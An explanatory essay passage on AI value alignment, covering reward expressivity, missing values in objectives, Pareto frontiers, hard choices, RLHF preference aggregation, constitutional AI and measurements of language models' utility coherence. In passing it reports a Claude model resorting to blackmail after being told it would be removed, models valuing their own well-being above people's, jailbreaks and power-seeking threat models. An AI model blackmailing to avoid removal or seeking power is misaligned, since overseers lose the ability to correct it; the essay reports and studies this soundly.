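*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example. A robot on a grid must always move in the same direction, but may choose which. A reward that depends only on the robot's position and move can't make all four acceptable policies better than every policy that changes direction. The paper also presents algorithms that find a suitable reward when one exists and report when none does.

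They then tried random tasks in small simulated environments, most with four states and three actions. Each task was a set of acceptable policies, and the reward had to make all of them equally good and better than every other policy. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward. The share of tasks with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. They also proved that even if a task has a suitable reward in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that works in all of them. A designer who finds a reward that expresses her values in a test environment may therefore need a different one elsewhere, even if her values stay the same.

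#### Limits on an average

Engineers sometimes set a limit on one objective instead of giving it a weight. For example, they might tell the assistant to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average privacy score at 4 or above. This goal breaks two of the axioms, even though it sounds reasonable.

With this limit, the summary (4, 4) is better than sharing everything (10, 0), which isn't allowed. Now suppose the assistant has a 50 percent chance of refusing to answer in each case. Sharing everything half the time averages (5, 5), and sharing the summary half the time averages (2, 7). Both are within the limit and the first is more helpful, so the preference reverses, which violates independence.

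The goal also violates continuity. It ranks the summary above refusing, and refusing above sharing everything. Continuity requires that some gamble between the summary and sharing everything be exactly as good as refusing. But any chance of sharing everything brings the average privacy score below 4, so every such gamble is worse than refusing.

Bowling and colleagues conclude that goals with such limits don't always fit their definition of a goal. A defender of limits could reply that this definition is too narrow. The mother who wanted to toss a coin for the concert ticket had a sensible reason to violate independence, at least if we describe the outcomes simply. The hypothesis is therefore true of goals that satisfy the axioms, but people will disagree about whether every reasonable goal does.

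Inconsistent behaviour doesn't refute the hypothesis, because people can pursue a coherent goal badly. Missing preferences are more of a problem. The nurse who can't rank caring for her father against running a clinic isn't indifferent between them, but a reward would have to represent her as either preferring one or finding them equally good.

### Values missing from the objective

None of these rules protects a value that the designers forgot to include. If human values are as complex as Yudkowsky claims, any list that people write down will probably leave something out. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, also credit him with the point that people can't foresee every situation an autonomous system will encounter. According to an influential argument in AI safety, a powerful optimiser will tend to drive down any value missing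 from its objective, because it can improve its score by using up whatever supports that value.

Suppose a care home has 100 hours of staff time a day for medical care, cleaning and conversation with residents. The residents' welfare is √*m* + √*c* + √*t*, where *m*, *c* and *t* are the hours spent on each. An AI system plans the staff's time, but its designers forgot to include conversation in its objective, so it maximises √*m* + √*c*. The table shows what happens as it moves hours out of conversation.

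| Medical care | Cleaning | Conversation | System's score | Residents' welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 50 | 10.0 | 17.1 |
| 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 11.5 | 17.3 |
| 45 | 45 | 10 | 13.4 | 16.6 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The residents benefit at first, because the home had been doing too little medical care and cleaning. Their benefit then starts to fall, but the system's score keeps rising, so anyone who watched only the score would think things were still improving. The last ten hours add just 0.7 to the score and reduce the residents' benefit by 2.4. The square roots in the objective don't prevent this, because they only balance the two values the designers remembered to include.

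This outcome depends on the three activities competing for the same hours, whereas in a real care home nurses would talk to residents while treating them. It also requires that more medical care and cleaning always raise the score, however much the residents already have, and that the system controls all the staff's time without anyone intervening. A manager who noticed that the residents were lonely could add conversation to the objective after a week. The argument is therefore much more worrying for a system with wide powers that people can't easily correct than for a scheduling program with a human manager.

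An objective can also become incomplete after its designers have finished it. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, imagines an AI assistant that must get its users' consent before doing anything important. As it becomes part of their lives, they come to trust it so much that they approve things they would once have refused. When the designers wrote the objective, explicit approval was a good sign that someone had chosen freely. The assistant's success has made approval a less reliable sign of free choice, but the objective still covers only approval.

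#### Setting a target

One way to protect values missing from the objective is to stop rewarding the system once it has done enough. If the care home's system gets no credit for more than 35 hours of medical care or 35 hours of cleaning, it gains nothing by assigning the remaining 30 hours to either task. If the staff spend those hours talking to residents, the residents' welfare is 17.3, almost the highest possible, even though the objective doesn't include conversation.

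However, the staff could also meet the objective by spending those 30 hours filling in forms. A bounded target protects conversation only if the system makes no changes beyond those its objective requires. The designers must also choose the target well, since a target of 50 hours each would protect nothing. And if staff sometimes call in sick, a system that maximises its chance of reaching 35 hours will keep taking spare hours to cover absences. The designers would have to specify what chance of success is good enough.

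Bounded targets suit some values better than others. A thirsty person wants only a limited amount of water, but someone who values saving lives will not think that the thirty-sixth life matters less because the system has already saved 35. Utilitarians in particular would object to a cap on total welfare, because the system would stop while it could still do more good.

### Keeping the choice open

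The designers could also avoid choosing a formula in advance. In multi-objective learning, a system can look for the Pareto frontier, the set of options for which no alternative does better on one value without doing worse on another. All three policies for private data are on the frontier. A policy that scored (3, 4) would not be, because the summary is more helpful and equally private. The system can discard such policies without information on how much anyone values privacy, and leave people to choose from the rest.

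Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method for serving people who weigh values differently. Each person compares pairs of courses of action, saying which they prefer overall and which they think does better on each value. From these answers, the method learns one set of scores for the whole society, rating how well courses of action do on each value. It also sorts people into groups that weigh the values similarly and learns a policy for each group. More groups can represent individuals more accurately, but the groups may differ very little from one another.

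The method assumes that people nearly agree about what each value means and disagree mainly about its importance. It also describes each group with a weighted sum, so it could never recommend the summary of the customer data, even to a group whose members would all choose it. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method in two artificial environments, and success there would not show whether real people's priorities fit a weighted sum.

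#### Do the weights come back?

Spizzirri argues that a system with a frontier must still select one policy from it when it acts, and that there are only three ways to do so. It can use an implicit weighting, which treats the values as comparable. It can pick arbitrarily, in which case it can no longer be said to follow human values. Or it can ask a person every time, which isn't practical for a system that makes many decisions. Written principles don't avoid the problem either, since telling a system to be helpful and harmless doesn't tell it what to do when the two conflict.

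Spizzirri is right that the system needs some way to choose, but an arbitrary choice is not always a failure. The person who couldn't decide how much weight to give her family had no preference between any two divisions that gave strangers between 20 and 64 hours. If a system picked 40 hours for her, it would not go against any of her preferences. Over a series of choices, it could avoid leaving her worse off by refusing, as she would, any option worse than one it has already turned down.

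Arbitrary choices are harder to defend when the values belong to different people. Spizzirri's example is a system that moderates online content and has to balance values such as free expression and user safety. If it picks a policy at random, the person whose post it deletes and the person the post threatens may each have a clear preference and a reasonable complaint. The frontier shows what each person would lose under each policy, but they still need a fair way to settle the dispute.

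Part of Spizzirri's case depends on Isaiah Berlin's view that some values have no common measure, which he takes to show that human values don't take the form of a utility function. That conclusion is too strong, since many people's choices in the experiments on giving and on the war dilemma came close to fitting one. Where people's preferences do leave some options unranked, a set of utility functions can represent those preferences without imposing a ranking.

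Spizzirri mainly objects to objectives that stop changing while the system continues to act, though, not to all formal objectives. He thinks fixed objectives are often adequate for limited tools that people monitor from outside, but become dangerous in systems that act more independently. Keeping a frontier makes it easier to change how much each value counts, but not to notice that a value is missing, because the frontier includes only the values the designers chose to measure.

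### Asking people about hard choices

Ruth Chang, who argues that two options can be on a par, would object to picking arbitrarily even for one person. In *Human in the Loop!*, she accepts that a machine may toss a coin when it doesn't know which option is better, or when the options can't be compared at all. But she thinks that two options being on a par never in itself justifies a coin toss. She proposes that machines recognise these hard choices and ask people to make them.

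Chang thinks people can respond to a hard choice by committing to an option or by drifting into one. *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, gives the example of a woman choosing a partner from Tom, Dick and Harry. She can commit to Harry, which makes him the best partner for her, or drift into a relationship with him while he remains on a par with the others. Her response also affects what she will have reason to do later. If Chang is right, a machine can't find the correct answer by studying the person's existing values more closely, because the person partly creates the answer by committing to it.

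Chang leads a project to build systems that work this way. *The Parity Model*, an article from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes how such a system might help with recruitment. If two candidates are on a par, the system alerts the hiring committee, which decides what matters most for the job. The committee's decision settles the case and changes how the system assesses later candidates. The project is small, with one year of funding and simplified models, so it can't yet show how well the idea would work in a real company.

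The system first has to identify which choices are hard. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that systems using multi-objective optimisation can't identify options that have no common measure. Suppose one policy scores 10 on helpfulness and 3.9 on privacy, while another scores 1 and 4. They could both be on the Pareto frontier, since each does better on one value, but almost everyone would choose the first. A system that asked for help whenever neither option was better on every value would interrupt people with many easy questions.

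The system could instead use the small-improvement test, and ask the committee whether a slightly better reference would settle the choice between two candidates. But the committee would have to answer many such questions before the system could predict which cases they would find hard.

Even a system that recognised hard choices perfectly might find too many for people to handle. Suppose it makes 10,000 decisions a day and people need five minutes for each hard one. If 1 percent are hard, one person could handle them in a little over eight hours. If 20 percent are hard, they would take about 167 hours, which is a full working day for 21 people. Wang also considers human oversight inadequate for many kinds of decision, and it wouldn't work for a self-driving car that has to act within a second.

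Recognising hard choices would not prevent every kind of misalignment either. Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang* (2026) illustrates misalignment with a case in which Anthropic's AI model Claude resorted to blackmail after being told it would be removed. Blackmail was not on a par with the acceptable alternatives, so a system good at recognising hard choices could still have done it.

Chang's proposal also gives a lot of influence to whoever answers the first few hard questions. In the coal-mine experiment, people's ratings of the arguments moved towards the side they favoured as they thought about the decision. A hiring committee could similarly come to believe that experience matters more than creativity because its members liked one experienced candidate. If the system then gave experience more weight, every later applicant would face a standard the committee had adopted to justify one choice.

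## Learning human values from data, and what language models have learned

Most of the data that AI companies collect about human values comes without explanations. To train a chatbot, they typically show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. The raters don't have to say how much weight honesty should get relative to kindness. A statistical model then computes a score for each answer from thousands of these choices.

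### From comparisons to scores

Engineers call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback. They use the comparisons to fit a reward model, which gives any answer a single score, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

The usual way to fit the scores is the Bradley–Terry formula. If *u*(*a*) and *u*(*b*) are the scores of answers *a* and *b*, the probability that a rater prefers *a* is

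e^*u*(*a*) / (e^*u*(*a*) + e^*u*(*b*)).

This is the noisy-choice model, exp(*βU*), with *β* set to 1 and only two options. Answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer 1 point ahead wins 73 percent of the time, and one 2 points ahead wins 88 percent. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the raters' actual choices most likely. If 80 of 100 raters prefer *a* and there are no other comparisons, *a* ends up about 1.39 points ahead.

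The formula assumes that each answer has one score, the same for every rater on every occasion, and that anyone who picks the lower-scoring answer has made a random error. A 55–45 split therefore counts as a near tie, though it could also come from two groups with strong, opposing preferences.

### When raters weigh two values differently

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's data. It could be a rater's income, the day of the week or the instructions she received.

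Suppose an assistant that answers questions about a company's customers can either share everything or politely refuse. Sixty percent of raters prefer sharing because they care more about helpfulness, and 40 percent prefer the refusal because they care more about privacy. If raters compare only these two answers, sharing gets the higher score.

Another possible answer is a curt refusal. Everyone likes it less than the polite refusal, but the privacy raters still prefer it to sharing. The table shows how often each answer wins and the scores the formula produces if sharing is set at zero.

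| Answer | Wins against sharing | Wins against polite refusal | Wins against curt refusal | Average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share everything | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Polite refusal | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| Curt refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

The polite refusal now has the highest score because raters always prefer it to the curt one. The scores imply that 58 percent of raters would choose the polite refusal over sharing, but only 40 percent do. Nobody's values have changed, but a chatbot trained on these scores would switch from sharing to refusing.

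Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that this happens in general. With hidden context, unlimited data and an equal chance of drawing every pair, the fitted scores rank answers by their average share of wins, which is a voting rule called the Borda count. Voters can sometimes gain by lying under this rule. If the helpfulness raters claimed to prefer the curt refusal to the polite one, sharing would rank first again, with an average of 60 percent against 50 for the curt refusal and 40 for the polite one.

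The scores also don't reflect how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. Suppose that 80 percent of students lose 1 unit of welfare when the chatbot mentions the grant and 20 percent gain 20 units. Mentioning it would bring an average gain of 3.2 units per student, but students would prefer the answer without it in 80 percent of comparisons. A utilitarian has as much reason as anyone to object to this result. Collecting more votes of the same kind wouldn't help, because they don't record how much each voter stands to gain.

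Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest giving each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. They tested this on data that Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, had collected by telling some raters to prefer helpful and honest answers and others to prefer answers that didn't go along with harmful requests. The method detected the conflict between these instructions from the raters' choices alone. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its safety training, often work by setting helpfulness against harmlessness. When the researchers penalised answers with a wide range of scores, the reward model became much less likely to favour the harmful answers that jailbreaks produce. A wide range is a useful warning that something is missing from the data, but engineers still have to find out what.

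### One person or many

A single rater who put helpfulness first on 60 percent of days and privacy first on the rest would produce the same table. The term "hidden context" covers both cases, and no one can tell them apart using only anonymous comparisons.

The two cases need different remedies, though. Customers who disagree with one another need a fair way to settle the matter, such as a compromise or separate settings for each. A person whose own weights shift from day to day may instead need more time to think or a reminder of what she chose yesterday, since no one else's preferences are involved. If she can't rank the options at all, the system should not assign her a ranking.

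Much research on "pluralistic alignment", or making AI systems respect a variety of values, is about disagreement between people. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) treats the preferences of different groups as separate objectives and looks for policies on the Pareto frontier between them. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, point out that standard training methods often assume that all raters have the same preferences. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, observes that developers, users, regulators and the people an AI system affects often want different things from it. He concludes that alignment is a governance problem, in which institutions have to decide whether a system is aligned enough, for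 whom and with what trade-offs.

None of this would help the nurse who can't choose between caring for her father and running a clinic. Even a reward model fitted only to her own choices would have to score one option higher or give both the same score, and so would the weighted sums in Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' method.

### Preferences as evidence about values

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to treating preferences as values. The dominant approach, which they call "preferentist", assumes that people roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, that rational agents maximise expected utility, and that an aligned AI system should satisfy either one person's preferences or everyone's combined.

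A preference ranks two options but leaves out the reason. A rater might prefer the shorter of two answers because it is clearer or because she is in a hurry, and these reasons lead to different predictions about the next pair. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would therefore model a decision in three steps. A person first evaluates the options by each of her values. She then combines these evaluations as far as she can, in a way that may depend on the situation and may leave some options unranked. Finally, she acts.

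Observing what people do may not be enough to fill in such a model. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite work by Armstrong and Mindermann on the possibility that a person who seems to pursue her goals well really has the opposite goals and pursues them as badly as possible. Her behaviour would be the same, and choosing the simplest explanation doesn't reliably rule this out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention, which also means trusting decisions more when people have thought about them for longer. That seems reasonable to me, but it is an assumption engineers make about people, and the data can't confirm it.

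They still think reward models can be useful for narrow tasks. Someone buying groceries usually knows how to trade quality against price, so one score may describe her preferences well. A single score is less suitable for an assistant that will help her for years, because her values may change in that time. If she takes up religion at 40, neither her earlier nor her later preferences are obviously the right ones to satisfy.

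Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align an assistant like this with the norms of its role instead of with preferences. Under those norms, a good assistant admits when it is unsure what the user wants, helps with hard choices without pretending to know the best option, respects the values behind a request, and may refuse to harm other people. They argue that raters already apply norms of this kind, for example when they judge which of two answers is less harmful rather than which one they would enjoy reading.

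I think Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are right about what the raters are doing. But the norms of a role can conflict just as Ross's duties can, for example when a user wants help with a plan that might hurt his brother. Role norms give designers fewer values to weigh, but designers still have to weigh them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also leave it to society to agree on the norms, which brings back the problem of disagreement between people.

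#### What alignment papers assume

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined how widespread the preferentist approach is. They started with four highly cited papers on training AI systems with human feedback and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They kept the 94 in which human values were a central concern. Two of the researchers read each paper and answered 13 questions about it.

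Of the papers surveyed, 79 percent neither defined nor described values. Eighty-two percent used preferences as a stand-in for values, while 9 percent based values on principles. Ninety-one percent didn't specify whose values they meant, and 87 percent used utility maximisation, explicitly or implicitly.

Smart and colleagues acknowledge that the last figure is less surprising than it sounds, because maximising a score is part of how reinforcement learning works. The four papers they started from were all about learning from feedback, so papers citing them were likely to use the same methods. An engineer can also use a reward model because it works, without believing that people maximise anything.

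Smart and colleagues go further and argue that anyone who uses preference optimisation is committed to monism about values. That doesn't follow, since a utility function can balance several values, as the parent's does. Their readings also provide little evidence on this point, because pairs of readers agreed only 54 percent of the time on whether a paper was monist or pluralist, compared with 84 percent on whether it used utility maximisation. They report about 85 percent agreement overall, but the rates in their table average about 70 percent.

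### Written principles

Developers can also write down the principles they want a model to follow. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic uses, the model drafts an answer, criticises the draft and revises it. Engineers then train the model on the revised answers.

Written principles such as "don't reveal someone's illness to her employer" can indicate what matters about a case, which raters' comparisons leave out. But the principles rarely come with weights, so the model still has to judge which one matters most in each case, as Ross thought people must do with their duties.

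Critics object that training turns all this judgment back into a score. Developers often have another AI model compare pairs of answers against written principles, and they can fit a reward model to its choices as they would to a person's. The chatbot then learns from the single number that the reward model gives each answer, even though the principles may name ten values.

A reward model doesn't need fixed weights for different values, because it scores a whole answer to a particular question. It can put privacy first when the question is about medical records and helpfulness first when it is about opening hours. But the score doesn't show how the judgment was made. If one answer scores 7.1 and another 7.0, they may be almost equally good, or the judge may have found them impossible to compare and picked one. Training on revised answers avoids the score but loses the same information, because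 the model has to settle on one revision each time.

Giving a model written principles also doesn't guarantee that it will follow them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubted in 2024 that models could learn to reason reliably about difficult moral questions by criticising themselves. Smart and colleagues say that the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to provide access to its archives because of the company's claims about constitutional AI, which nobody had independently evaluated.

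### How human-like AI motives need to be

A model could learn to give good answers for reasons that no human would have. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say they expect training to produce a tangle of strange drives that happen to earn high scores. They argue that these drives would lead to disaster once the system was much more capable or faced new situations.

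The philosopher Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, finds it plausible that AI systems will have strange motives but is less sure that this would lead to disaster. He grants that a system that pursued slightly wrong long-term goals hard enough would create a world with almost nothing that people value. But he thinks developers should aim instead for a system that follows instructions safely and will not resist shutdown or seize power.

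The most important motives in such a system are about actions rather than long-term results. It would check whether an action follows its instructions, just as a person with a rule against lying checks whether what she is about to say is a lie. She won't lie today even if refusing means she will tell five lies later. Similarly, the system would follow an instruction to shut down, even though it could then never follow another instruction.

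The system's ranking of outcomes would have to change with the date, as Ann's did for promises, so if it had a utility function, it would have a different one tomorrow. Carlsmith sees nothing irrational in this, because the system's preferences could still be coherent at any given moment. He also doubts that avoiding money pumps matters much in practice, since someone who wants to succeed in life would usually gain more from a public speaking class than from learning to avoid them.

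Carlsmith thinks an AI system's motives could be quite unlike a person's, as long as it behaves safely in the dangerous situations it actually meets. He compares it to image-recognition software, which makes some mistakes that no person would but can still be reliable enough to use.

Carlsmith acknowledges several difficulties. People will want some AI systems to pursue long-term results, such as making money without breaking the law. The harder a system pursues the money, the more pressure it puts on the rule, and it may find a harmful method that the rule doesn't cover. Strange motives also make it harder to predict how the system will apply a rule in a new situation. He would therefore restrict what the system is able to do as well as shape its motives. He still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives to keep an AI system that is smarter than people from seeking power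 over them. (Carlsmith was about to join Anthropic when he wrote the essay, but he was speaking only for himself.)

If Carlsmith is right, developers don't have to put all of human value into a system's goals to make it safe. The system would still have to understand a good deal about human values to carry out an instruction like "look after my father while I'm away". But his next essay, *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, argues that in one area, philosophy, it is important for AI systems to reason as people do.

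### Measuring the values of language models

LaCroix writes that AI systems have no inherent values, only the objectives people program into them. But training can produce patterns of choice that nobody programmed, and researchers have begun to study these patterns with methods developed for studying people.

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had language models choose between many pairs of outcomes and fitted a utility function to the choices. Their formula resembles Bradley–Terry, except that each outcome's utility varies between choices, following a bell curve. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) reports that larger models' preferences were more transitive and fitted a utility function better. Larger models also came closer to maximising expected utility when choosing between gambles.

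Some of these preferences were disturbing, which shows that a model can have coherent preferences that few people would endorse. Pierucci and colleagues report that in some contexts models valued their own well-being above that of people, and that they valued human lives differently depending on where the people lived. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, discounted the future hyperbolically, as people often do.

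Smart and colleagues suggest it is unsurprising that models behave like utility maximisers, since developers train them with methods that assume utility theory. This may partly explain the behaviour. But reward models score answers to users, and it isn't obvious why training on those scores should give a chatbot consistent preferences about whose lives to save.

Seror tested moral choices more directly, with a survey based on the same theory as GARP. The survey put a price on each moral option, as the experiments on giving did, to test whether about forty models chose consistently. Pierucci and colleagues report that at least one model from each major provider behaved as if it were maximising a fairly stable moral utility function. This does not show how many of the forty did so, or whether those models weighed values or followed a simple rule, as participants in the war dilemma could have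 done.

#### Better versions of the same outcome

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, argue that it is too easy to fit a utility function to a fixed list of choices. They ask whether a model's preferences carry over to new cases. If a model prefers outcome A to outcome B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. For example, if it would rather a town got a library than a swimming pool, it should not choose the pool over a library with longer opening hours.

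They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three better and three worse versions of each. After checks by people and by another model, GPT-5.5, they kept 100 sets of seven versions. Each model they tested then compared every version with 30 other outcomes, 20 times per pair, with the order of the two options reversed in half the trials. A set passed against a given outcome if the model never chose a better version less often than a worse one. The table shows the percentage that passed for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with step-by-step reasoning off or on.

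| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

These results from June 2026 count against the claim that coherence grows with a model's size, since the middle model did best in both columns. They also depend heavily on how researchers ask the questions. Switching on reasoning, together with a differently worded prompt, raised the same model's pass rate by 17 to 33 percentage points. The models aren't unusual in this, since people's moral trade-offs also change with the format of the question. Still, anyone who quotes a model's "values" should say how the researchers obtained them.

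Ajayi and colleagues intended the test to be strict. One small dip anywhere in the seven versions fails the whole set, so a pass rate of 58.6 percent doesn't mean that 41.4 percent of the model's choices were inconsistent. A person's answers would probably dip now and then too, and we would need human scores on the same test to say whether the models are less coherent than people.

Some of the failures may not be incoherence, because the models could not answer that they had no preference. The nurse can't rank her father and the clinic. If she had to choose, she might pick her father, then later pick the clinic even though choosing her father now came with a slightly better room, and she would fail this test.
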